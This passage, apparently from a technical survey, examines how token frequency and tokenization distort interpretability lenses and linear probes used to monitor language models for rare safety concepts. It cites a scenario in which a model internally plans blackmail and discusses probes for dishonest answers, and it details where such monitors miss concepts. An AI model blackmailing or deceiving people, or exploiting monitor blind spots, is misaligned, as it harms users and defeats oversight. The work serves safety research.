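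Belrose and colleagues did not break the bias down by token frequency, but the formula weights each token by the probability the model gives it, so frequent tokens count most. A bias of 4 bits means that, for tokens drawn in proportion to the model's own probabilities, the lens's average probability is typically too low by a factor of 16. The logit lens therefore probably gives many frequent tokens too little probability.

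Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Pythia-6.9B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. In early layers, the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability, and most of its top-ranked tokens came from outside the 1,000 most frequent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this happens because the lens decodes early layers poorly. If its top token is close to arbitrary, it will usually come from this larger group, which contains tens of thousands of tokens. The outlier dimensions may also contribute. Most of those in the last layer are not outliers in earlier layers, so an early reading lacks much of the default that favours frequent tokens.

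The tuned lens errs in the opposite direction, ranking frequent tokens too high. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, its top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these early candidates.

This is consistent with the tuned lens's low bias. Suppose a lens ignores the state and always gives each token its average probability, such as 5% for "the". No other token is as frequent, so "the" ranks first at every position. The lens's average probabilities are all correct, but its top-ranked tokens are the same for every text.

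Gupta and colleagues interpret the early readings as the model's own predictions, based on word frequencies, before it has processed the context. But the lens might have been responsible, because its training loss gives more weight to frequent tokens. To test this, they retrained the tuned lens with the contribution of the token "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers.

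That result is weaker than it looks because all tokens share the same matrix and offset, so a lens that learns to raise "a", "of" and "and" may raise "the" along with them. Down-weighting several hundred frequent tokens at once would be more informative. Gupta and colleagues also argue that a fault in the loss would affect all layers, not just the early ones. But a lens should rely more on word frequencies when the state contains little information about the next token, which happens mainly in early layers.

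An observation by Gurnee and colleagues favours the other explanation. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and removing the offset made its readings nearly identical to those of the logit lens. All of the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output there came from the offset, which is the same for every input. If the same is true of Pythia, the frequent tokens in early readings come from the lens and are little evidence of what the model is representing.

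Someone looking for a rare concept should therefore not draw conclusions from either lens at early layers. A rare token may top an early logit lens list by chance, and it may be missing from an early tuned lens list only because it is rare. Neither Belrose et al. nor Gupta et al. tested the J-lens. Gurnee et al. compared how often the lenses recover known words but did not sort the words by frequency.

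### Correcting the scores

All of these distortions can be reduced after training, without changing the model. The order of the corrections matters. The first step is to centre the scores at each position by subtracting their average over the vocabulary:

$$c_v(x) = s_v(x) - \frac{1}{V}\sum_w s_w(x).$$

This gives the same result as subtracting the mean row from the unembedding. It takes almost no compute and discards nothing that affects the ranking. Cosines and sparse decompositions require centring the vectors themselves.

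The next step is to subtract each token's default score and, if the spreads differ, divide by its spread:

$$z_v(x) = \frac{c_v(x)-m_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

Here $m_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's centred score over a sample of ordinary text, measured with the same lens at the same layer. Suppose "the" has a centred score of 9, with a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the name of a toxin has a centred score of 3, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The uncorrected list ranks "the" far higher, but the corrected scores are 0.3 for "the" and 4 for the toxin.

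Centring has to come before the division. If the common shift adds 6 to every score, dividing two tokens' scores by their spreads of 1 and 1.5 turns the shift into 6 and 4. The token with the smaller spread then has an advantage of 2, which subtracting a common amount later can't remove.

The corrected score measures how unusual a token's score is for that token, rather than how likely the model is to produce it. This is often what a safety reader wants, but most of the false entries will be rare tokens, because dividing by the spread gives every token about the same chance of passing a threshold by accident and most of a vocabulary is rare. In the example with 101,000 tokens, about 3.2 would still pass a threshold of 4 by chance. If the rarest three quarters of the vocabulary behave like the rest, they will account for three quarters of these false entries. Under-trained tokens are a particular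 problem because a tiny spread can turn a meaningless fluctuation into a high score, so it is best to exclude them before ranking.

The sample of ordinary text also affects the result. If it comes from a service for toxicologists, the toxin's default will be high, and the correction will hide conversations that are typical of that service. Many of the same conversations would stand out if the sample were general web text.

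A cruder alternative is to delete words that keep appearing. Gurnee and colleagues did this for a related lens that reads whole words, after noticing that a few words ranked near the top in many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. They found the filter effective but not principled. It also prevents the lens from detecting the deleted words when they are relevant.

### Removing directions from the state

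Another approach is to remove the directions that carry information about frequency. If the columns of $V_k$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of unit length, the filtered state is

$$x' = x - V_kV_k^\top x .$$

A common choice of directions to remove is the leading singular directions of the unembedding, along which its rows are largest overall. It is best to subtract the mean row from every row before computing these directions. If the mean row is large, the leading direction of the uncentred matrix will point roughly along it, and removing that direction will do much less to separate frequent tokens from rare ones.

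*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) applied such a filter to the vectors that individual MLP units add to the residual stream. In a model with 405 million parameters, it compared randomly chosen units with units whose input and output directions were strongly coupled. Without a filter, the tokens that the coupled units promoted most had a median frequency rank of 9,249, compared with 11,286 for the random units. This gap narrowed as the filter removed more leading directions, up to eight. Removing the first direction left at least 99.9% of the typical vector's length, so a small part of a vector can influence which tokens it appears to promote.

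Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, used a much stronger filter on vectors that summarise whole texts. They gave three models a short passage about the logit lens. Before filtering, the top six tokens for Llama-3.1-8B were "the", a comma, "a", a quotation mark, "in" and "that". After filtering, they were "activations", "neur", "ambre", "viewpoints", "representations" and "sole". Three of these clearly relate to the passage, but "ambre" and "sole" do not, so the filter lets some noise through.

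Wu and colleagues found that frequent tokens depend on both the strongest and the weakest directions of the unembedding. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing the weakest directions improved the vectors more than removing the strongest. A filter that removes only leading directions may therefore miss much of the frequency signal. But removing both ends is drastic, and even the mildest version tested discards half of all directions. It raised the average score on a set of text comparison and search tasks by up to 14.1%. Those tasks measure how well a vector summarises a text, so the gain is only weak evidence that a lens has become better at finding one rare word.

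Filtering can also remove information that the model needs. *Outlier dimensions* reports that setting the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12b to zero reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. More varied output therefore doesn't prove that a reading is better.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of the strongest directions of the unembedding hold clusters of ethically troubling words, so a filter that removes those directions to suppress "the" could also erase the words a safety reader is looking for. Before using such a filter, it is worth listing the tokens with the largest entries along each direction to be removed, and checking how much of the centred row of each word of interest would remain.

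### Comparing a token with itself

If the words of interest are known in advance, it is often simplest to compare a token's centred score only with its own scores in control texts that lack the concept. Its default score and spread then affect both sides equally. With enough controls, one can also estimate how unusual the score is. Of $N$ control texts, let $n$ be the number in which the token scores at least as high as in the text under study. The proportion

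$$\frac{n+1}{N+1}$$

then estimates how often the token would score that high by chance, provided the text under study resembles the controls in everything but the concept.

Finding suitable controls is the main difficulty. If the controls are ordinary web pages and the text under study is about chemistry, a toxin's score may rise because all chemical terms do. Harmless chemistry texts of similar length and format would be a better comparison. The reader should also choose the layer and position beforehand, or apply the same search to the controls. Picking the highest of many scores makes a chance result more likely.

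The number of control texts determines the smallest p-value the comparison can produce, which is 1 in 1,000 with 999 controls. That may be enough for checking a few words in a single investigation. Testing all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary would produce about 100 results at this level by chance, so the method cannot replace a ranked list for finding unexpected concepts. A monitor that screens a million conversations for one token would raise about 1,000 false alarms at this level, and would need far more controls to set a stricter threshold.

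## Concepts that no single token names

Centring and rescaling can correct a token's score, but they cannot add tokens to the vocabulary. Many dangerous ideas have names that take several tokens, so a lens that ranks tokens individually can show only pieces of those names.

### Names in pieces

In the blackmail scenario from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens's top entries at one position include "black" and "ext". The first begins "blackmail" and the second presumably begins "extortion". Someone who knows the scenario can complete both words, but a monitor that searched the list for "black" would also flag text about black coffee.

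"Prompt injection" is a milder case. Each word appears in the lens as its own token, but a reader has to recognise that the two belong together. "Injection" could also come from a medical text, and "prompt" from almost any discussion of chatbots.

Some fragments are unrelated to the word's meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), give the example of "northeastern", which is split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". They trained probes to recover the preceding tokens from the state at a word's last token. In Llama-2-7b, recovering them became harder around layer 10, which they interpret as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. A model may therefore represent a word well even where its pieces are hard to find.

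Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on 126 prompts that each require an unstated intermediate concept whose name is one to four tokens long. The lens usually found concepts with single-token names, but its success fell sharply as the names grew longer. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens did not help. A likely reason is that a model's tendency to output "mail" depends on whether it has just output "black", which an average over unrelated contexts does not capture. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens may not cleanly show a plan whose key concept has no single-token name, even if the model represents it.

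### Chinese tokens in Qwen

Whether an idea has a single token depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen3.6-27B has many Chinese tokens, some of which express what English needs a phrase for. A J-lens fitted to this model lists four of them in similar circumstances: 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence").

These Chinese tokens tend to appear where the genre of a text is unclear. For example, when "the drummer boy marched in line," is followed by a line break, the words read like prose but the break suggests verse. The Chinese tokens appear at the break, and "song" or "poem" appears in the lens shortly after. When extra text makes the genre clear, the Chinese tokens are much less prominent and the genre appears earlier. They are also rarer in Wikipedia articles than in ambiguous text such as crossword clues and tweets.

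Subtracting the tokens' directions from the state made the model worse at working out the context, which suggests the directions have a role in the computation. The evidence is preliminary, since steering can also damage a model in nonspecific ways. Models with mostly English vocabularies may represent the same idea without a token for it, but nobody has shown this. Anyone searching a Qwen model's lens for a dangerous concept should include its Chinese names, because one of them may be a single token even if the English name is not.

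### A vector for each whole word

Gurnee and colleagues' template lens gives a vector to any word on a list drawn up in advance. They used about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages that end just before $w$ would naturally appear and never contain it. The model under study reads the passages, and the states at their final positions are averaged into $\mu_w$. The word's template is

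$$t_w = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the words have in common. Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot anyway.

The link to the J-lens is Stein's lemma, which holds if the states $x$ follow a Gaussian distribution. If $g(x)$ is the probability that the model says $w$ next, then

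$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x-\mu)\big].$$

The left side is the average effect of the state on the probability of saying $w$, which is close to what the J-lens measures. The right side points along the template if the passages are representative of contexts where $w$ comes next. Real states are not Gaussian, so the match is only approximate.

On the blackmail transcript, the template lens lists "blackmail". In a prompt about photosynthesis, it ranks the full word first, while the J-lens shows only "phot". On the 126 prompts, its success hardly depended on the number of tokens. Swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates also changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". Swapping only the first fragments of their names could not do this.

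Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes makes the mistake of jumping ahead to the answer in early layers. It is also mediocre at predicting the next word. On transcripts where that word was on the list, the final-layer reading ranked it in the top ten only 67% of the time.

For rare safety terms, the method has the advantage that a badly placed unembedding row cannot distort the reading, because the formula for $t_w$ does not contain the word's row. But the passages must lead the model to predict that particular word. If the model has learned little about a toxin, the toxin's template may represent toxins in general.

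Each word takes a few hundred runs of the model, which adds up to a lot of computation for a whole dictionary but is manageable for a watch list. *Template lens*, a public release for Qwen3.6-27B, includes a panel of 175 words for detecting deception. Another release for the same model, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, covers 13,731 words and phrases.

### Phrases that nobody listed

The oracle lens, also from Gurnee and colleagues, doesn't need a list. It uses two extra models, a reconstructor and an oracle. The reconstructor learns from existing templates to turn any phrase into a vector. The developers use it to build a dictionary of phrase vectors, then break down many internal states into sums of those vectors. The oracle trains on these sums and learns to propose phrases for a given state. Reinforcement learning then rewards the oracle when the vectors for its phrases add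 up to something close to the original state.

In the blackmail scenario, the oracle lens for Claude Haiku 4.5 produced "blackmail him by revealing" at an innocuous word in an email's sign-off. In a conversation about an acetaminophen overdose, it produced a phrase about a toxic dose before the assistant replied. *Oracle Lens*, a public version for Qwen3.6-27B, also outputs names such as "Adam Smith" that the model never says.

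A trained oracle could produce false descriptions. Keeping the reconstructor fixed while the oracle learns should limit this problem, because the two cannot develop a private code. But the phrases account for only 31% of the variance of the rescaled states on average.

### Guessing the rest of the name

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, introduced a method called Concept Lens that needs neither a fixed list nor extra models. One of their prompts asks Llama-3.1-8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate concept is "black hole". The J-lens ranks "black" eighth at layer 24. Concept Lens works from there to the full name in three steps:

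1. It takes likely first tokens from the top hundred entries of the lens's list. The model sees the original prompt, a statement that it will think of a concept, and one of these tokens, and it completes the name. The method keeps up to 25 candidates per layer, each at most four tokens long.
2. It puts each candidate in a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. It records the states during this unrelated sentence, subtracts the averages for 300 calibration words, and combines the results into a vector $v_C$.
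3. It converts both the candidate's vector and the original state with the lens, and ranks the candidates by the cosine between them,

$$\cos\big(\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell v_C),\ \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The same ranking includes ordinary tokens, with their rows scaled to equal length. Long rows therefore have no advantage in the final list, although they can still affect the choice of first tokens. The rows are not centred, so a shift they share can change how tokens rank against candidates.

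Gong and colleagues tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 prompts. They also tried the method with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that changes how the calculation passes backward through the layers to improve early readings. A prompt counted as a success if the target concept reached the top ten at any middle layer.

| Method | Average success | Range with the right answer added to the candidates |
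|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 36.6% | 80.2–98.8% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 54.5% | 81.8–95.9% |
| Template lens | 21.7% | 67.5–80.8% |

The last column shows that the template lens did poorly mainly because its list, even when enlarged to 38,400 entries, contained only 25.7% of the target concepts. Someone with a watch list already knows which words to look for and can add them to the template lens's list, so the gap in the first column overstates the advantage of Concept Lens for that use.

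Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the name in 89.9% of cases, so much of the difficulty is probably in getting that token onto the list. If the token is rare, it may have a poor unembedding row, and the lens may then rank it too low for the search to try it.

The prompt also contributes many of the candidates. When the models guessed from the prompt alone, their candidates included the target in 54% of cases on average, compared with 44% using J-lens tokens and 62% using R-lens tokens. These prompts describe the target indirectly, but a concealed plan may leave no such description in the text, so the search could do worse in the cases that matter most for safety.

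The scoring step does depend on the internal state. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed but replaced the state with one from a prompt about a different concept, the share of targets ranked in the top ten candidates fell from 61–88% to 1–11%. Scoring is less reliable for names with the same first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". The method scored the right concept higher in both prompts for only 19 to 26 of 37 such pairs, depending on the model.

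Counting success at any layer is generous, because the models had between 26 and 52 eligible layers. A random ranking would almost never pass, but a reader who doesn't know the answer has to judge ten entries at every layer. At a single layer of Qwen3.6-27B, Concept Lens found the target for only 1.1% of prompts with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens, and the public oracle lens mentioned it for 2.2%. That layer comes just before the ones where first tokens are easiest to read, so a poor choice of layer can cause these methods to miss nearly all the targets.

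Gong and colleagues also compared costs on Qwen3.6-27B. The figures leave out fitting the underlying J-lens.

| Method | Preparation | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Template lens | 20–30 GPU-hours, plus $1,500–2,000 for writing passages | 0.56 seconds |
| Oracle lens | An estimated 2,000–4,000 GPU-hours for one layer | 5.1 seconds for one layer |
| Concept Lens | At most 0.1 GPU-hours | 4.4 seconds for 52 layers |

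Concept Lens is cheap to set up for an investigation, but several seconds per prompt is slow for monitoring live traffic.

### Splitting words to separate spelling from meaning

A lens may miss a concept with a long name because the name is split into several tokens, or because such concepts tend to be rarer and the model never formed this one. Gong and colleagues separated these explanations by taking 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and splitting each into two tokens, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". This changes the word's tokens but keeps its meaning and its frequency in the training text the same.

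The experiment also has a known right answer, because each word already has its own J-lens vector. Gong and colleagues used the second step of Concept Lens to derive a new vector from each split word, then checked which of the 500 original vectors was closest. The closest vector was the correct one for 98.0–99.8% of the words. Using only the first fragment's vector gave 29.0–58.2%, and averaging the two fragments' vectors gave 23.4–66.8%.

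The models therefore recognise a familiar word in an unfamiliar spelling, and their states contain the information needed to identify it. When a token-by-token lens fails on such a word, the limitation is in the lens. But the split words appeared in the input text, so the experiment does not test whether a lens can find a concept that is absent from the text. It also used only words common enough to have a token in every vocabulary. Extending it to rare tokens would be difficult because their original J-lens vectors depend on poorly trained rows and would be a poor standard of comparison.

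### What lies outside the J-lens directions

Even a concept with a single-token name is mostly represented in directions that the J-lens does not identify. Gurnee and colleagues recorded Claude's state just before it answered requests of the form "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each difference vector as a sum of 16 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. These sums accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

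The 93% is the share of one concept's vector that the sum fails to reproduce, not the share of concepts that the lens misses. A lens can rank a token first on the basis of a small component. The percentage is also hard to judge without a baseline. The best 16 of 150,000 random directions in $d$ dimensions capture roughly $250/d$ of a random vector's squared length, which is about 5% for 5,120 dimensions and 1.5% for 16,384. Anthropic has not published the number of dimensions for Claude.

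Interventions are more informative. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, then replaced that item's vector with another's. Swapping only the J-lens components put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainders, scaled to the same size. The remainders' effect disappeared when the researchers also kept the relevant J-lens components at their original values in every layer. The J-lens component, though small, therefore largely controls what the model can report. This is partly expected, because J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on output.

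What remains outside the J-lens component still carries information that the model uses. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether probes could recover which concept fills which role from the J-lens component alone. In Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-12B, these probes mostly did no better than probes on a random subspace of the same size. A list containing "blackmail", "executive" and "assistant" may therefore not show who is blackmailing whom.

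A concept can also affect the model's behaviour without its name appearing in the lens. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the token "past" ranked low on the J-lens's list for a past-tense sentence, although the model continued such sentences in the right tense. The output of a probe for tense, which needs no token, rose by about six standard deviations on the same kind of sentence, even after the researchers removed the probe's J-lens component.

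## Training a probe for a rare concept

A probe computes a score $s = w\cdot h_\ell + b$, and it learns the direction $w$ from labelled states. It never uses the unembedding, so a badly placed unembedding row for a nerve agent's name cannot change the score. Most of the distortions that the geometry of rare tokens causes in lenses therefore do not affect probes.

### How token geometry can still reach a probe

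The state that a probe reads begins with the token's embedding. If two tokens had identical embeddings, they would produce identical states in every layer when placed in the same context, and no probe could tell them apart. Real embeddings differ at least slightly, and later layers can enlarge the difference or infer the word from its context, but they do this imperfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of how token frequency affects the circuits that researchers find in models, cites evidence that the attention heads responsible for copying repeated text work less well on rare tokens, although the task is the same for any token.

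In a tied model, the input embeddings also contain the common shift. If the shift is 0.82 times as long as a typical row, as in Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's model, and all rows are equally long, the part specific to each token is only about 57% as long as the whole row. The normalisation before the first attention module divides by the whole length, so the specific part shrinks. Trained weights can compensate for this, and nobody appears to have measured how much of the effect remains in the middle layers, which most probes use.

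The states also vary much more in some directions than in others. Whether or not rare tokens cause this unevenness, it can make a concept harder to learn from few examples. How much harder depends on the type of probe.

### Shifting and rescaling the states

Replace every state $h$ with $h' = Ah + c$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $c$ is a fixed shift. A probe with

$$w' = (A^{-1})^\top w,\qquad b' = b - w'\cdot c$$

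gives every example the same score as before, because $w'\cdot h' + b' = w\cdot h + b$. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, chooses the direction and offset that make the labels most probable. Without a penalty on large weights, every solution for the old states has an equally good counterpart for the new ones, so shifting or stretching the states changes nothing.

This guarantee is least useful when data are scarce. If a probe has fewer training examples than the state has dimensions, some direction almost always separates the two classes perfectly. Making $w$ longer then always improves the fit, so the result depends on a penalty or on when training stops, and the effect of either depends on the scale of the states. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained harmfulness probes on 450 prompts, with states of 3,584 or 4,096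 dimensions. They report that penalties behave erratically across layers unless one first standardises each dimension.

Two simpler probes do not require fitting. A difference-of-means probe uses $w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, the average positive state minus the average negative one. A cosine probe scores a state by its cosine with $\mu_+$ minus its cosine with $\mu_-$. The table shows what happens to each probe after retraining on altered states.

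| Probe | Same shift added to every state | Directions rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | No change | No change |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | No change if the offset is exempt | Changes |
| Difference of means | Threshold moves, ranking stays | Changes |
| Cosine | Changes | Changes |

The offset's exemption from the penalty is easy to overlook. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their linear probes with liblinear, a solver that by default penalises the offset along with the other weights.

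### A small gap beside a large spread

Suppose that positive and negative states differ by 0.2 along one direction, and that each class has a spread (standard deviation) of 0.1 there. This direction alone would give an AUROC of 0.92. A second direction has a spread of 50 and nothing to do with the concept. With 20 positives and thousands of negatives, the average of the positives along the second direction will typically be off by

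$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 11.2,$$

which is about 56 times the real gap. A difference-of-means probe will therefore point almost entirely along the useless direction, and its AUROC will be 0.50. Collecting more examples is hopeless, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. It would take about 16 billion positives before the second direction added no more noise to the scores than the first.

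Dividing each direction by its spread returns the AUROC to 0.92. The gap becomes 2, and the error along the second direction becomes 0.22. Subtracting the mean from all the states doesn't help, since it leaves the gap and both spreads unchanged.

A penalty on large weights causes a milder form of the same problem in logistic regression. To turn a gap of 0.2 into a difference of 4 in the score, the probe needs a weight of 20. The usual penalty is proportional to the squared weight, which is 400 here. After rescaling, a weight of 2 is enough, and its square is 4. Logistic regression is still less prone to this problem than a difference of means, because a direction that doesn't separate the training examples does little to improve the fit.

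Standardising each dimension works only if the directions of large spread line up with individual dimensions, as outlier dimensions do by definition. Otherwise, one needs the whole covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$w = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-),$$

which is the same correction that the template lens makes. For a rare concept, the plentiful negatives can supply $\Sigma$. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe a probe of this kind but leave testing it to future work.

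Rescaling also can't make up for a lack of positives. If the states in the example had 4,096 independent, rescaled directions instead of two, small errors along the useless ones would add up and the AUROC would be only 0.58. With 1,000 positives, it would be 0.84. A concept with gaps along many directions would need far fewer examples.

Real safety concepts can be much easier than this. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) computed a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts in ten widely used languages. In three models, the resulting direction separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of 23 languages. But they had hundreds of prompts per language, and harmfulness is a broad concept.

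### How often a model has met the concept

A separate question is whether a model represents a concept in a form that a linear probe can find when the concept itself, rather than any particular token, was rare in the training data.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as which capital belongs to which country. For each kind, they used eight examples to fit a linear map from the state at the subject ("France") to the final state that yields the object ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit a subject's state to try to make the model name a different object, and counted how often this worked.

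In OLMo-7B, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects occurred together in the training text. The correlations with subject frequency and object frequency alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Average success exceeded 90% once the pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the co-occurrence count mattered more than the stage of training. Relations that were frequent enough already had good linear maps after 41 billion of about 2 trillion training tokens.

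These thresholds are weak evidence of how many mentions a safety concept needs. The linear map has to work for a whole set of pairs, whereas a probe needs only one direction that separates two classes. The evidence is also correlational, and Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations to future work. Still, a model may be able to use a rare safety concept stored in a form that linear tools read poorly, as it can with some rare facts. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but the linear edit worked only 44% of the time.

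In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly varied the frequency of a safety concept in training data. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of toxic content, and then trained a linear toxicity probe on each attention head. When 4chan supplied 25% of the training text, the probes were on average about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than in the model trained without it, and more heads reached high accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that frequency helps a safety probe, but the average gain is small. Adding 4chan text also increased the amount of training data and introduced a new style of writing, so the toxicity itself may not explain the whole gain.

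A model may have read a lot about harm in English but very little in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages, those with less than 0.1% of the web archive Common Crawl, received lower scores than harmful prompts in common languages. A threshold set on common languages could therefore miss harmful prompts in low-resource ones. One or two examples of each class in the new language often improved classification.

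Balani and Panda found a more serious loss when the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. They trained probes in English and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. The table gives some of the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Harmless prompts from an unrelated source | Harmless prompts with similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
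| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The results for a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, were similar. A general measure of translation quality did not explain the drops in AUROC. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same on that measure, but their AUROCs fell by 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 respectively between the two tests.

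Fragmentation may be part of the reason. Qwen's tokenizer used about 8.2 tokens per English word for the Telugu prompts and 5.2 for the Amharic ones. But it used 5.3 for Hindi, which lost much less than either. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of splitting words from that of having little training text. The two tests also differed in their harmful prompts, not just in the wording of the harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts in the harder test, which come from the XSTest benchmark, depend on double meanings such as "killing" a computer process. A small translation model may lose these, especially in the languages it handles worst.

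Unusual wording can weaken a probe even when the content is ordinary. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements with typos, odd word order or translation, then trained and tested truth probes on the rewritten versions. On simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 and did worse as the wording became less probable under the model. But the probes were not consistently more robust on topics whose original wording was more probable. If probability is a fair proxy for how much the training text covers a topic, more text about a topic would not by itself make a probe more reliable.

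### Recognising a rare word and anticipating one

In BERT, probes recognised rare words more accurately than frequent ones, which suggests that rarity does not make all of a model's states worse. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) trained classifiers to identify which of 1,000 words a state came from, with one training example per word. The error rate was 40% for words that occurred more than 10 million times in BERT's training text and 3% for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times. Frequent words have more meanings and appear in more contexts, so their states are more spread out. The radius of the smallest sphere enclosing the states from ten uses of a word correlated at 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

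Words split into several tokens were also easy to identify. The classifier had a 4% error rate on them, compared with 17% on whole words, even though it used only the state at the first piece. BERT processes text in both directions, so that state can reflect later pieces. In a left-to-right model, the first piece's state cannot reflect later pieces, so a probe has to use the state at the last piece or a later position.

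The compact states of rare words are more of a problem for cosines. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared BERT's cosines with human judgements of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For the most frequent words, people judged that 54% of pairs had the same meaning, but a threshold on the cosine classified only 25% that way. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) proposes that frequent words' longer vectors cause this. Extra length lowers a cosine only if it lies in directions that the two states don't share, as one would expect of widely spread states. A cosine probe with one threshold for all words may therefore treat common and rare words differently.

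*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) reports that the states for rare tokens were sparsely scattered and mixed with those for other tokens. Most tokens that occurred about 1,000 times or less in training never appeared among the 1,024 nearest stored states. This appears to contradict the BERT results, but the two studies used different states. A nearest-neighbour language model stores the state from which it predicts a token, whereas Zhou and colleagues used the state at the word itself. Both results can hold if a rare word is hard for a model to predict but easy to recognise once the model has read it. In that case, a probe that looks for a toxin's name in a user's message has an easier task than one that must raise an alarm just before the model writes the name.

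In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons that specialise in rare tokens. They replaced the output of each neuron in the last MLP of GPT-2 and Pythia models with its average and measured how much the prediction loss changed. About 1% of the neurons had an exceptionally large effect on rare tokens, and no comparable group stood out for common ones. They left out the rarest tokens because the results for those were unstable, so the experiment does not cover under-trained tokens.

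Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found that these neurons were no more clustered than randomly chosen ones. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were also similar, with a correlation of 0.89. So there is no separate module for rare tokens that a monitor could watch. A probe in a middle layer reads the state before the neurons in the last MLP act, so they can't affect its score at that position.

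### Learning from a handful of positives

For many rare concepts, the main difficulty is finding enough labelled examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether using many negatives can partly make up for having few positives. They trained probes with 1 to 10 positives on two tasks: detecting spam with Gemma-2-9b, and detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. One version used as many negatives as positives, and the other used 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty. The table shows the average change from using the larger number of negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC.

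| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The extra negatives helped most when positives were very scarce, but the benefit did not clearly carry over to new data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes trained on 1 to 10 positives to text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. Both tasks also included only examples where the model knew the right answer. This is reasonable for a study of dishonesty, but it excludes cases where the model understands a concept poorly, which are probably more common for rare concepts.

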